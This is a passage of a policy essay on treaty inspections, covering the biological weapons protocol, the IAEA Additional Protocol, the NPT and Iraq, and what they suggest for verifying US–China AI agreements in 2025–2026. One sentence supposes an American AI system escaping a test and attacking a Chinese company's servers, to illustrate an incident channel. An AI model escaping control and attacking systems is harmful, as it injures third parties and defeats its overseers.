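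Most other governments were willing to accept the compromise. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that more than 50 of about 55 participating states had endorsed the text as the basis for a final agreement. It also counts only 16 American working papers among more than 450, compared with 78 from South Africa, and finds little sign in them that the United States had objected to the whole approach from the start. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) cites an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. The other delegations were unwilling to continue without the United States.

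Countries might not have agreed on the protocol even with American support. Iran and Pakistan wanted Western countries to give up their export controls on biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that could have narrowed the original ban. It is also unclear whether the American decision depended on who was president. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the text too. But Harris, the critic of the 1991 retreat, had since coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, and she wrote that the administration would have "embraced" it.

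In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered this work defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed, since such work is hard to distinguish from a weapons programme. The projects show that the biodefence objection concerned real secrets, and also why other governments might have wanted to inspect American sites.

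### The national security exclusion

The IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol, a supplement to its safeguards, after its inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A state that adopts it must report much more about its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit places beyond its declared nuclear facilities, usually on 24 hours' notice. The United States was allowed to keep nuclear weapons and did not have to accept safeguards, but it signed its own version on 12 June 1998, hoping to persuade states without nuclear weapons to do the same.

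The American version of the Additional Protocol follows the IAEA's model but adds a national security exclusion. The United States need not apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. The text does not define the phrase, and the American government decides when the exclusion applies.

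The exclusion lets American agencies leave a site out of the declaration, so the IAEA may not learn from it that the site exists. It also lets the government refuse an IAEA request to visit a location on the grounds that the visit would expose protected work. The government does not have to show the IAEA what it is protecting, and the IAEA cannot appeal.

Managed access applies to places that the government is willing to open. The host can cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route, as under the chemical convention. In the IAEA's model, the host must still let inspectors do what is needed for credible assurance that nothing is hidden. The exclusion has no such condition. If inspectors ask to see a building in which one room contains warhead components, a host using managed access might close the room and find another way to answer their questions. Under the exclusion, the host can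 keep them out of the building altogether.

The protocol took more than ten years to enter into force. The Senate approved it in 2004 but required the president to certify first that the government had prepared to use the exclusion and managed access, and had assessed how vulnerable its sensitive sites were. Congress passed the implementing law in 2006. The law lets private owners refuse consent to an inspection, in which case the government must seek a warrant, and it excludes Defense and Energy department sites of direct national security significance from declarations and inspections. The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009.

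This exclusion did little damage to the protocol's main purpose. IAEA inspectors in Japan or Germany look for signs of a secret weapons programme, but the United States openly has nuclear weapons and has not promised to give them up. Hiding a warhead plant from the IAEA therefore does not hide a violation. Under an agreement that limited American AI development, however, the government could use an excluded site to hide one.

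### Who would object to AI inspections

The groups that limited these treaties would also have something to protect in an AI agreement.

| Group | What it sought to protect | What AI inspectors might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Military sites, secret biodefence work | Military uses of AI, classified computing |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Warhead designs and materials | Supercomputers that simulate warheads |
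| Companies | Production methods, reputation | Training methods, model weights, customers' data |
| Senators | Owners' constitutional rights, control of samples | Company records and foreign access to them |

The weapons laboratories could both design AI inspections and be subject to them. Sandia's experience at Votkinsk would make it an obvious place to develop monitoring equipment. But Lawrence Livermore runs the El Capitan supercomputer, which simulates nuclear weapons using more than 40,000 processors of a kind that can also train AI models. Under the 2025 draft US–Chinese agreement, a cluster of that size would far exceed the monitoring threshold. Its operators would have strong reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out, even if nobody used it to train a banned model.

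AI companies' position is harder to predict because they resemble both the chemical manufacturers and the drug companies. Their largest data centres, like large chemical plants, are few and visible, and inspectors could count the chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Mahley's objection about tens of thousands of sites would then be much weaker. But model weights, like a bacterial culture, are easy to copy, so AI companies share the drug companies' fear of theft.

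Chemical companies, unlike drug companies, also had a commercial reason to support inspections, since they would have lost trade if the United States had stayed out of the convention. Belfield proposes creating a similar incentive for AI by making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. A government could apply that rule to its own companies and refuse chips to countries that rejected inspections. This approach would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, than on countries that import them.

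The Senate would probably ask for something like its rule on chemical samples. The AI equivalent of a sample would be a record of what a group of chips had computed, and senators could demand that all such records be analyzed in the United States. China could then demand the same for its own records, and American inspectors would have to examine them in China, perhaps on equipment that Chinese officials had already checked.

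A national security exclusion could put much more off limits to inspectors. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the large cloud companies also sell computing to the armed forces. If an AI agreement excluded every location "associated with" national security work, as the Additional Protocol does, the American government could argue that some of the largest commercial data centres were exempt. A narrower exclusion could cover only the machines doing military work, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that those machines were not training a banned model. China would expect the same exclusion, and American officials would then have the same doubts about exempt Chinese sites that other countries have about exempt American ones.

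## Inspections that bind only some states

The United States could exclude its secret sites from the Additional Protocol because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the basis for the IAEA's inspections, did not oblige it to accept any. The NPT lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons and choose what to open to inspectors. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must place all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. This is the best-known example of discriminatory inspection, which binds only some parties. Under reciprocal inspection, every party accepts the same duties.

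Governments that must admit inspectors often complain that others do not have to. The history of equal and unequal inspection duties only partly supports the idea that equal duties would make inspections acceptable.

### The allies' complaints

In 1967 some of the strongest objections to the NPT's inspections came from American allies with large civil nuclear industries. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries belonged, with France, to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which had its own inspectors. According to a declassified history of the negotiations released by the State Department, Euratom owned all fissionable material in civilian use in its member countries and could keep even national officials out of four facilities. Its members wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's work rather than replace it. The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's safeguards as "self-inspection".

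West German officials feared that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets, according to an American intelligence report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. A state could already keep Soviet inspectors out, because IAEA rules let it reject them. Fisher's March 1967 *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* passed on an American expert's view that a written assurance on this point would satisfy the Germans. But the worry about industrial secrets outlasted such assurances. An Australian diplomatic cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, describes a German official contradicting his own ambassador's claim that it was no longer an issue.

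Italian officials were more concerned about competition. France did not intend to sign the treaty, and Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry feared that companies would move their nuclear investments there to escape inspection. He also argued that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Japan had already voluntarily placed its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, so it could hardly object to inspection itself. Its industry feared espionage, and its diplomats wanted inspectors to follow the flow of nuclear material instead of being allowed to examine every facility.

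The treaty could not impose equal duties because the Soviet Union refused to accept safeguards on itself. In November West Germany suggested that states refusing safeguards should also lose rights under the treaty. Fisher told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that the Soviet Union would clearly reject this and that France would see it as a provocation.

### The American and British offers

American officials had been preparing a partial answer since the spring. The draft memorandum for President Johnson that Fisher sent to Rusk in March suggested inviting the IAEA to inspect American civilian plants, to calm allied fears about espionage and interference with industry. On 2 December 1967 Johnson publicly offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. The same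 phrase later appeared in the American version of the Additional Protocol. According to a press report in Papers Past, the offer covered more than 80 reactors. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The allies welcomed these offers but did not drop their objections. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". On 6 December, the West German ambassador to NATO still asked for reciprocal and non-discriminatory safeguards, and his Italian colleague could not support any of the three drafts under discussion. In January, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 7557 to State Department* (1968), Chancellor Kiesinger acknowledged progress on safeguards but continued to criticise the treaty's inflexibility.

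The offers answered the complaint about competition fairly well, because American and British companies would face the same inspectors as German ones. They did much less to reduce inequality between states. A government that openly makes nuclear weapons has little reason to steal fuel from its own power stations, so the United States gave up almost nothing by letting inspectors visit them. American officials more or less admitted this in March 1968, when Romania asked for controls on nuclear and non-nuclear parties alike. Culver Gleysteen, a US arms control official, replied that the Soviet Union would refuse such a treaty, and that Romania would be no safer if the Soviets accepted it. He was right about safeguards, since their purpose was to catch a country making its first bomb.

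The treaty's final text let states reach agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty only in 1975, after Euratom had agreed its terms, and Japan followed in 1976. France, the Soviet Union and China later made voluntary offers of their own. The offers from the five nuclear-weapon states are still narrow. For 2024 the IAEA's conclusion covered only material in "selected facilities" in those states, which it found had remained in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allowed.

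Although the NPT is unequal, it spread inspections more widely than any equal treaty had before it. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* documents that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, opposed it because it would have denied India the option of a bomb while China had one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that at a 2024 meeting members without nuclear weapons were increasingly sceptical of the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The 2026 review conference again failed to agree on a final document, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. The main grievance of the members without nuclear weapons is that the five nuclear powers have kept theirs, and wider inspections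 of American power stations would not change that.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil objected to the NPT in the 1960s as an affront to its sovereignty and because it banned nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Brazil and Argentina stayed outside the treaty for decades while they developed rival nuclear programmes. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The Quadripartite Agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA also lets in international inspectors. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both accepted inspections by a neighbour before they accepted the unequal treaty.

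ABACC (2025) presents this system as an inspiration for other disarmament efforts. An agency can be expected to praise its own work, but the two countries have kept the arrangement going for more than three decades, through many changes of government. However, conditions were unusually good, since neither country had nuclear weapons, their programmes were of roughly similar size, and both had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s. The inspections may have been a result of the countries' reconciliation as much as a cause of it.

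Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol and, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Brazil*, believes that adopting it should be voluntary. In May 2026 Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference that the right to peaceful nuclear energy was "inalienable and sovereign in nature", and warned against political conditions and "selective practices". Brazil was one of 47 states with safeguards agreements that had no Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025, while 144 had one.

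Fairness may not be Brazil's only reason for not accepting the Additional Protocol. In 2004 it screened its uranium enrichment centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting its technology. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which it says will carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. It has been consulting on safeguards for the programme since 2022. The protocol requires wider access than Argentina does, which could expose more of this work. Brazil's willingness to admit Argentine inspectors is therefore weak evidence that equality would make it accept the protocol.

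### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq's inspection duties were the most unequal. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to admit inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. Iraq had no right to inspect anyone else, and economic sanctions were to stay until it complied.

Inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had possessed chemical and biological weapons before the war and had come close to building a nuclear weapon. For years afterwards it hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme, and inspectors learned of these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

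Saddam also had good reason to fear the inspectors, because the United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him during the same years. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. So the inspectors were a personal danger to the ruler whose consent they needed. On captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

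Almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so a tour would have shown how he was guarded. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. He would have blocked inspectors at these places whether he still had weapons or had none but feared assassination, so the pattern of obstruction could not show which explanation was true.

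Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, conclusions that Coe and Vaynman describe as based almost entirely on presumption. Analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence, since Iraq was known to be good at concealment. By that reasoning, an inspection that found nothing did not count for much in Iraq's favour.

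The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no such weapons. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspections had therefore helped to disarm Iraq without convincing the United States that it was disarmed. The United States was wrong about the weapons but had some basis for suspecting Saddam's intentions.

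Equal duties would not have removed Saddam's main fear, because a right to inspect American bases would not have made him safer in his palaces. But they might have restrained the United States. If the CIA had used American inspectors at Votkinsk to organise a coup in 1988, the Soviet Union could have expelled them and used its own inspectors in Utah in the same way. Iraq had no inspectors at an American site, so it could not have retaliated like this.

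### What equal duties achieved

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention are the main examples of equal duties among many states. The parties to the European treaty inspected one another and destroyed more than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the NPT, lets no state keep the banned weapons. The United States and Russia had to destroy the largest stocks, and the last declared stock was gone by July 2023.

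India refused to join the NPT, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stock of chemical weapons and destroyed it. Pakistan also rejected the NPT and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. This suggests that governments that resent unequal rules are more willing to accept equal ones. But nuclear weapons matter far more to both countries than chemical weapons, so they might have refused to give up a nuclear option even if the five powers had offered to disarm too.

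The conventional forces treaty treated its parties equally, but that did not keep Russia in it when the balance of power changed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. It objected to NATO's expansion and to limits on the forces it could station in parts of its own territory, rather than to inspections as such.

Rules that are formally equal can also burden some signatories more than others. Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. In one, the press is free, and civilian companies with no part in defence or internal security own the sites that inspectors visit. In the other, the government conceals much of its business, and the military owns the sites and helps keep the regime in power. A foreign government would learn little from a visit to the first country that it could not have read, but the same visit to the second might reveal corruption, weak forces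 or disloyal officers. Eisenhower's Open Skies plan offered formally equal rights of this kind, and Khrushchev rejected it.

An open state can carry the heavier burden if it has more sites to inspect and more trade secrets to lose. The American delegation made this complaint about the biological weapons protocol. Losses of such different kinds are hard to add up, so two governments may each believe the same treaty favours the other.

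### Two designs for AI

The 2025 draft US–Chinese agreement is close to the reciprocal model, since it gives both countries the same duties. The Chinese government would probably find the visits harder to accept than the text suggests, because foreigners know less about Chinese data centres, their owners and their links to the armed forces. The chip register would also cause it a problem. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a full list with serial numbers could show which chips had arrived despite the restrictions and how China had obtained them.

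The American government might object that equal limits would burden the United States more, because its companies have more computing power to leave idle. The government would also face the kinds of domestic objections that limited earlier treaties.

Other countries could object that an agreement between two rivals left them out. A country that joined without a seat on the draft's Executive Council would lack the veto that protects the two rivals from challenge inspections. Outsiders might also doubt that the two would report each other's violations if both wanted to preserve the agreement. The Soviet Union had a similar doubt about Euratom. Brazil and Argentina addressed this kind of doubt by letting the IAEA inspect as well, and the United States and China could admit a third party for the same reason.

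Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the other design. An International AI Agency would set standards for developing the most powerful models, monitor whether members met them, and promote access to the technology. In time it might send auditors to the largest data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. Because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, a country could not rely on chips it had stockpiled before breaking the rules.

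Belfield's plan is formally more equal than the NPT because the agency would monitor American companies too, but control of the chips would be unequal. He says the plan needs the active participation of only a few chip-producing places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He also proposes that a US-led project with allies carry out the largest training runs, so the countries that set the rules would also own the most powerful models.

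Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the chip agreement arrogant and say that it divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He expects countries that import many chips but do not yet regulate powerful AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent the agreement. Brazil's warning about political conditions on nuclear energy would apply almost word for word to conditions on chips.

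China would have the strongest objection, because Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without it, and it could later be asked to admit inspectors from a body that its rivals had designed. He replies that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain them. That would benefit China if the exporters kept their word, but a Chinese government that remembered Iraq might doubt that they would, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam while demanding that he admit inspectors. China could instead spend more on making its own chips, which Belfield concedes the existing controls also encourage it to do.

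An agency could copy the NPT more closely by exempting the leading AI powers, but Gleysteen's defence of the nuclear exemption would not apply to AI. Safeguards were meant to detect a country's first bomb, so there was little point in applying them to countries that already had bombs. If the danger is an AI model more powerful than any that exists, the leading countries are the most likely to build it, and the agency would be exempting the countries it most needed to inspect. The exemption would make more sense if the aim were only to stop existing capabilities from spreading.

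The leaders could soften the inequality with voluntary offers like Johnson's, and these would be worth more than his was in 1967. The United States did not make its bombs in the power stations it opened to the IAEA, but American companies train their most powerful models in commercial data centres. An offer to open those centres would expose the activity that other countries fear, unless the government excluded them on grounds of national security.

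## What the United States government has said about checking AI agreements

In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian reactors to international inspectors. The Trump administration has made no comparable offer for AI data centres. In 2025 and 2026 it rejected international control of AI, agreed with China to talk about AI's risks, and announced a shared principle on the military use of AI. None of its main statements on these subjects mentions inspections, so it is unclear whether the administration would refuse them or has not yet had to decide.

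### Two speeches at the UN

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to check a treaty on biological weapons rather than an agreement on AI, and he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

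The proposal was a change from 2001, when American officials concluded that even the most intrusive inspections would not produce reliable information about biological weapons. Trump did not explain what data the new system would examine. It would need nobody's permission to search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, much like national technical means. Examining laboratories' own records would require access to the laboratories, and drug companies and biodefence officials would have the same reasons to object as before. Other governments would also want to know who built the system before they trusted its findings.

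The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier the General Assembly had agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, neither of which had the power to carry out inspections.

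Kratsios objected to international organisations having authority over AI. He did not discuss an agreement under which two governments send their own officials to check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. That treaty gave no international body control over American missiles. His objection therefore applies more strongly to an international AI agency like the one Belfield proposes than to inspections between two governments.

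### The September 2026 agreement with China

A year later the administration was discussing AI risks with China directly. On the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive and as part of trade consultations.

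Bessent's remark about transparency is the closest these American statements come to the language of verification, but he was describing information that each government would choose to give.

Trump seemed to want even less. On 24 September, as he prepared to receive Xi at the White House, he said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said China's position was the same, but this was at best roughly true, since The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

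The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet next by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was a page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but both governments announced the channel and the November talks.

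Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what kind of notification each side would give. Suppose an American AI system escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company's servers. American officials could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, which might stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. But Chinese officials would gain no right to examine the model, its records or the building where it ran, so they would have to take the explanation on trust. A government could also hide an incident by not reporting it.

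War on the Rocks finds that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and are not arms control. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and communicate more easily. The main precedent it cites is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

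A channel of this kind can become useful for verification later. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which War on the Rocks traces back to the hotline. Under the INF Treaty, signed three months later, they used the centres to exchange the data and notifications that its inspections depended on. But when they agreed to set up the centres, they had almost finished negotiating the treaty for other reasons, and the hotline had not brought inspections any closer in 1963.

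An article in War on the Rocks argues that the two countries are unlikely to go further soon. The same AI technology serves civilian and military purposes, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to reveal what they can do. Governments are also unsure how much military advantage AI will eventually bring, so they have reason to avoid any limit that might deprive them of it.

In November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit organisation. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

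An exchange of testing methods could help a future agreement, because two governments could not check a rule requiring tests before deployment, like the one Baker and colleagues use as an example, until they agreed on what counted as an adequate test. Still, Bessent spoke of sharing practices, which is much less than allowing Chinese officials to see the results for an American model or run their own tests. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further, because it let each side take its own measurements.

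### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his speech to the summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to A News, a Turkish outlet. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

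Trump's wording was broader than Kratsios's because "anything to control" AI, taken literally, would include a limit on training runs that Washington and Beijing negotiated between themselves. Yet the next day Trump told reporters at the White House that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that the administration had not announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

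Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). His statements are compatible if he objects to rules that other governments impose or that cost American companies a great deal, but would accept rules that he negotiates himself and that cost them little. But only two months earlier he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so his statements are a poor guide to what he would sign.

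Bessent announced the most specific result on 20 November, in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second statement is narrower than the first because it covers only major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, software might then choose hundreds of targets without breaking the rule.

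The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. China has therefore not publicly committed to the rule as Bessent worded it. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since Xi could have agreed to more than his government published.

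| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Continued dialogue on AI, including joint work to prevent its misuse and abuse |
| September: human control | Not among the reported outcomes | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| November: military AI | Humans involved in all military decisions, no autonomy for major actions | AI in general to remain under human control |
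| November: rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More communication, coordination and cooperation on AI |

The two leaders did not put the military understanding into any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The American government had not yet published its readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the Chinese one. Frudd reported that the White House did not respond when the Epoch Times asked for more information about the agreement.

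Neither the September statements nor the reported outcome of Shenzhen provides for verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Checking it would be difficult even with inspectors, who could watch an officer approve targets during an exercise, because each army controls its own software and could change the settings the next day. The November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons was also a statement of principle.

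The Shenzhen summit did not revive nuclear weapons inspections either. Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November and issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

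### Silence and refusal

The administration has clearly refused to let international organisations govern AI. It has not publicly refused to let Chinese officials inspect American data centres under a treaty between the two countries, or to let an outside body with no power to make rules check compliance with such a treaty. Trump's "anything to control" remark comes closest to a general refusal, but he was talking about regulation, and he announced guardrails the following day.

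The American government's silence on inspections is weak evidence of its intentions, because the United States and China have only exchanged views, and neither has yet accepted a limit that the other could check. American officials also have reasons to stay silent whatever their views on inspections. Offering access early would give away a concession and alarm American companies, while refusing it early would let China present itself as the more open of the two. American positions on missile inspections changed sharply in 1987, once a treaty was close.

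The administration has said more about limits on AI than about checking them, and those statements are less encouraging for a treaty. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He said the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, but a cap on training runs would affect competition a great deal. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", and a president who believes that has little reason to accept a cap, however well inspectors could check it.

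### Chips, companies and the armed forces

The administration's actions that autumn support the view that it preferred measures it could control without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own.

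The Straits Times reports that Bessent's Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the rules, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent was therefore building the AI dialogue while tightening the controls. These policies are compatible if the dialogue concerns only accidents and misuse. They would be harder to combine in a treaty that limited computing power, because China would probably ask for chips in return for opening its data centres. The American government could then use the controls as a bargaining counter, if it were willing to relax them.

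Export controls also create a demand for one-sided inspections. Commerce Department officials already visit foreign companies, including some in China, to check that buyers use American goods as they promised. To restrict chip rentals, officials need to know who is using the chips in data centres abroad, which means asking the operators for records or visiting the sites. The United States is not offering foreign officials similar access to its own computers.

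Trump also said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, KJZZ reported. If he did this, more of the computing power that an AI agreement limited would be in the United States. The American government could regulate it more easily, but foreign inspectors would have to enter the country to see it.

Within the United States, the administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

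The accord's auditors could help an inspection system by getting companies used to outsiders examining their work. But China would have little reason to rely on them, because it does not help choose them and no court could make a company admit them. Congress had to pass a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections, and an AI treaty would need a similar law to bind companies that had signed only a promise.

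The armed forces are expanding their use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would increase the military's AI and drone capabilities. This expansion is consistent with the Shenzhen understanding, under which a human could still approve each major operation. But it gives the United States more systems whose operation it would want to keep secret, and more reason to leave the term "major" undefined.

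### Positions in Congress

Some members of Congress want firmer rules than the president does. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills on military AI, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Frudd writes that the bills aim to preserve human accountability and judgement and protect human skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November.

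A law of this kind would make part of the Shenzhen understanding binding on American commanders, and Congress could question them about it. Chinese officials could read the law and follow any public hearings, which would give them some evidence of American practice, although they could not see how a classified system worked. The United States would learn less from a Chinese regulation if the Chinese armed forces applied it in secret.

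Representative Yassamin Ansari, also an Arizona Democrat, goes much further. In November she wrote that Congress's top priority must be to restrain the leading AI laboratories, "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and that this could not wait until 2027. VOA quotes her response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that humanity might lose control of the technology. The United States would not need foreign inspectors for a ban it imposed alone. If Congress made the ban depend on China doing the same, members would have to decide what evidence of a Chinese pause they would accept and what access to American laboratories they would allow in return.

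## What the Chinese government has said about checking AI agreements

The Chinese government has published far more than the Trump administration about how countries should govern AI together, but it has said just as little about inspections. In its main texts from October 2023 to July 2026, it supports testing and monitoring AI but neither accepts nor refuses foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories or data centres. China's record on weapons treaties is better evidence of what it might tolerate. It has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants for decades, but it refuses to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons.

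### The official texts

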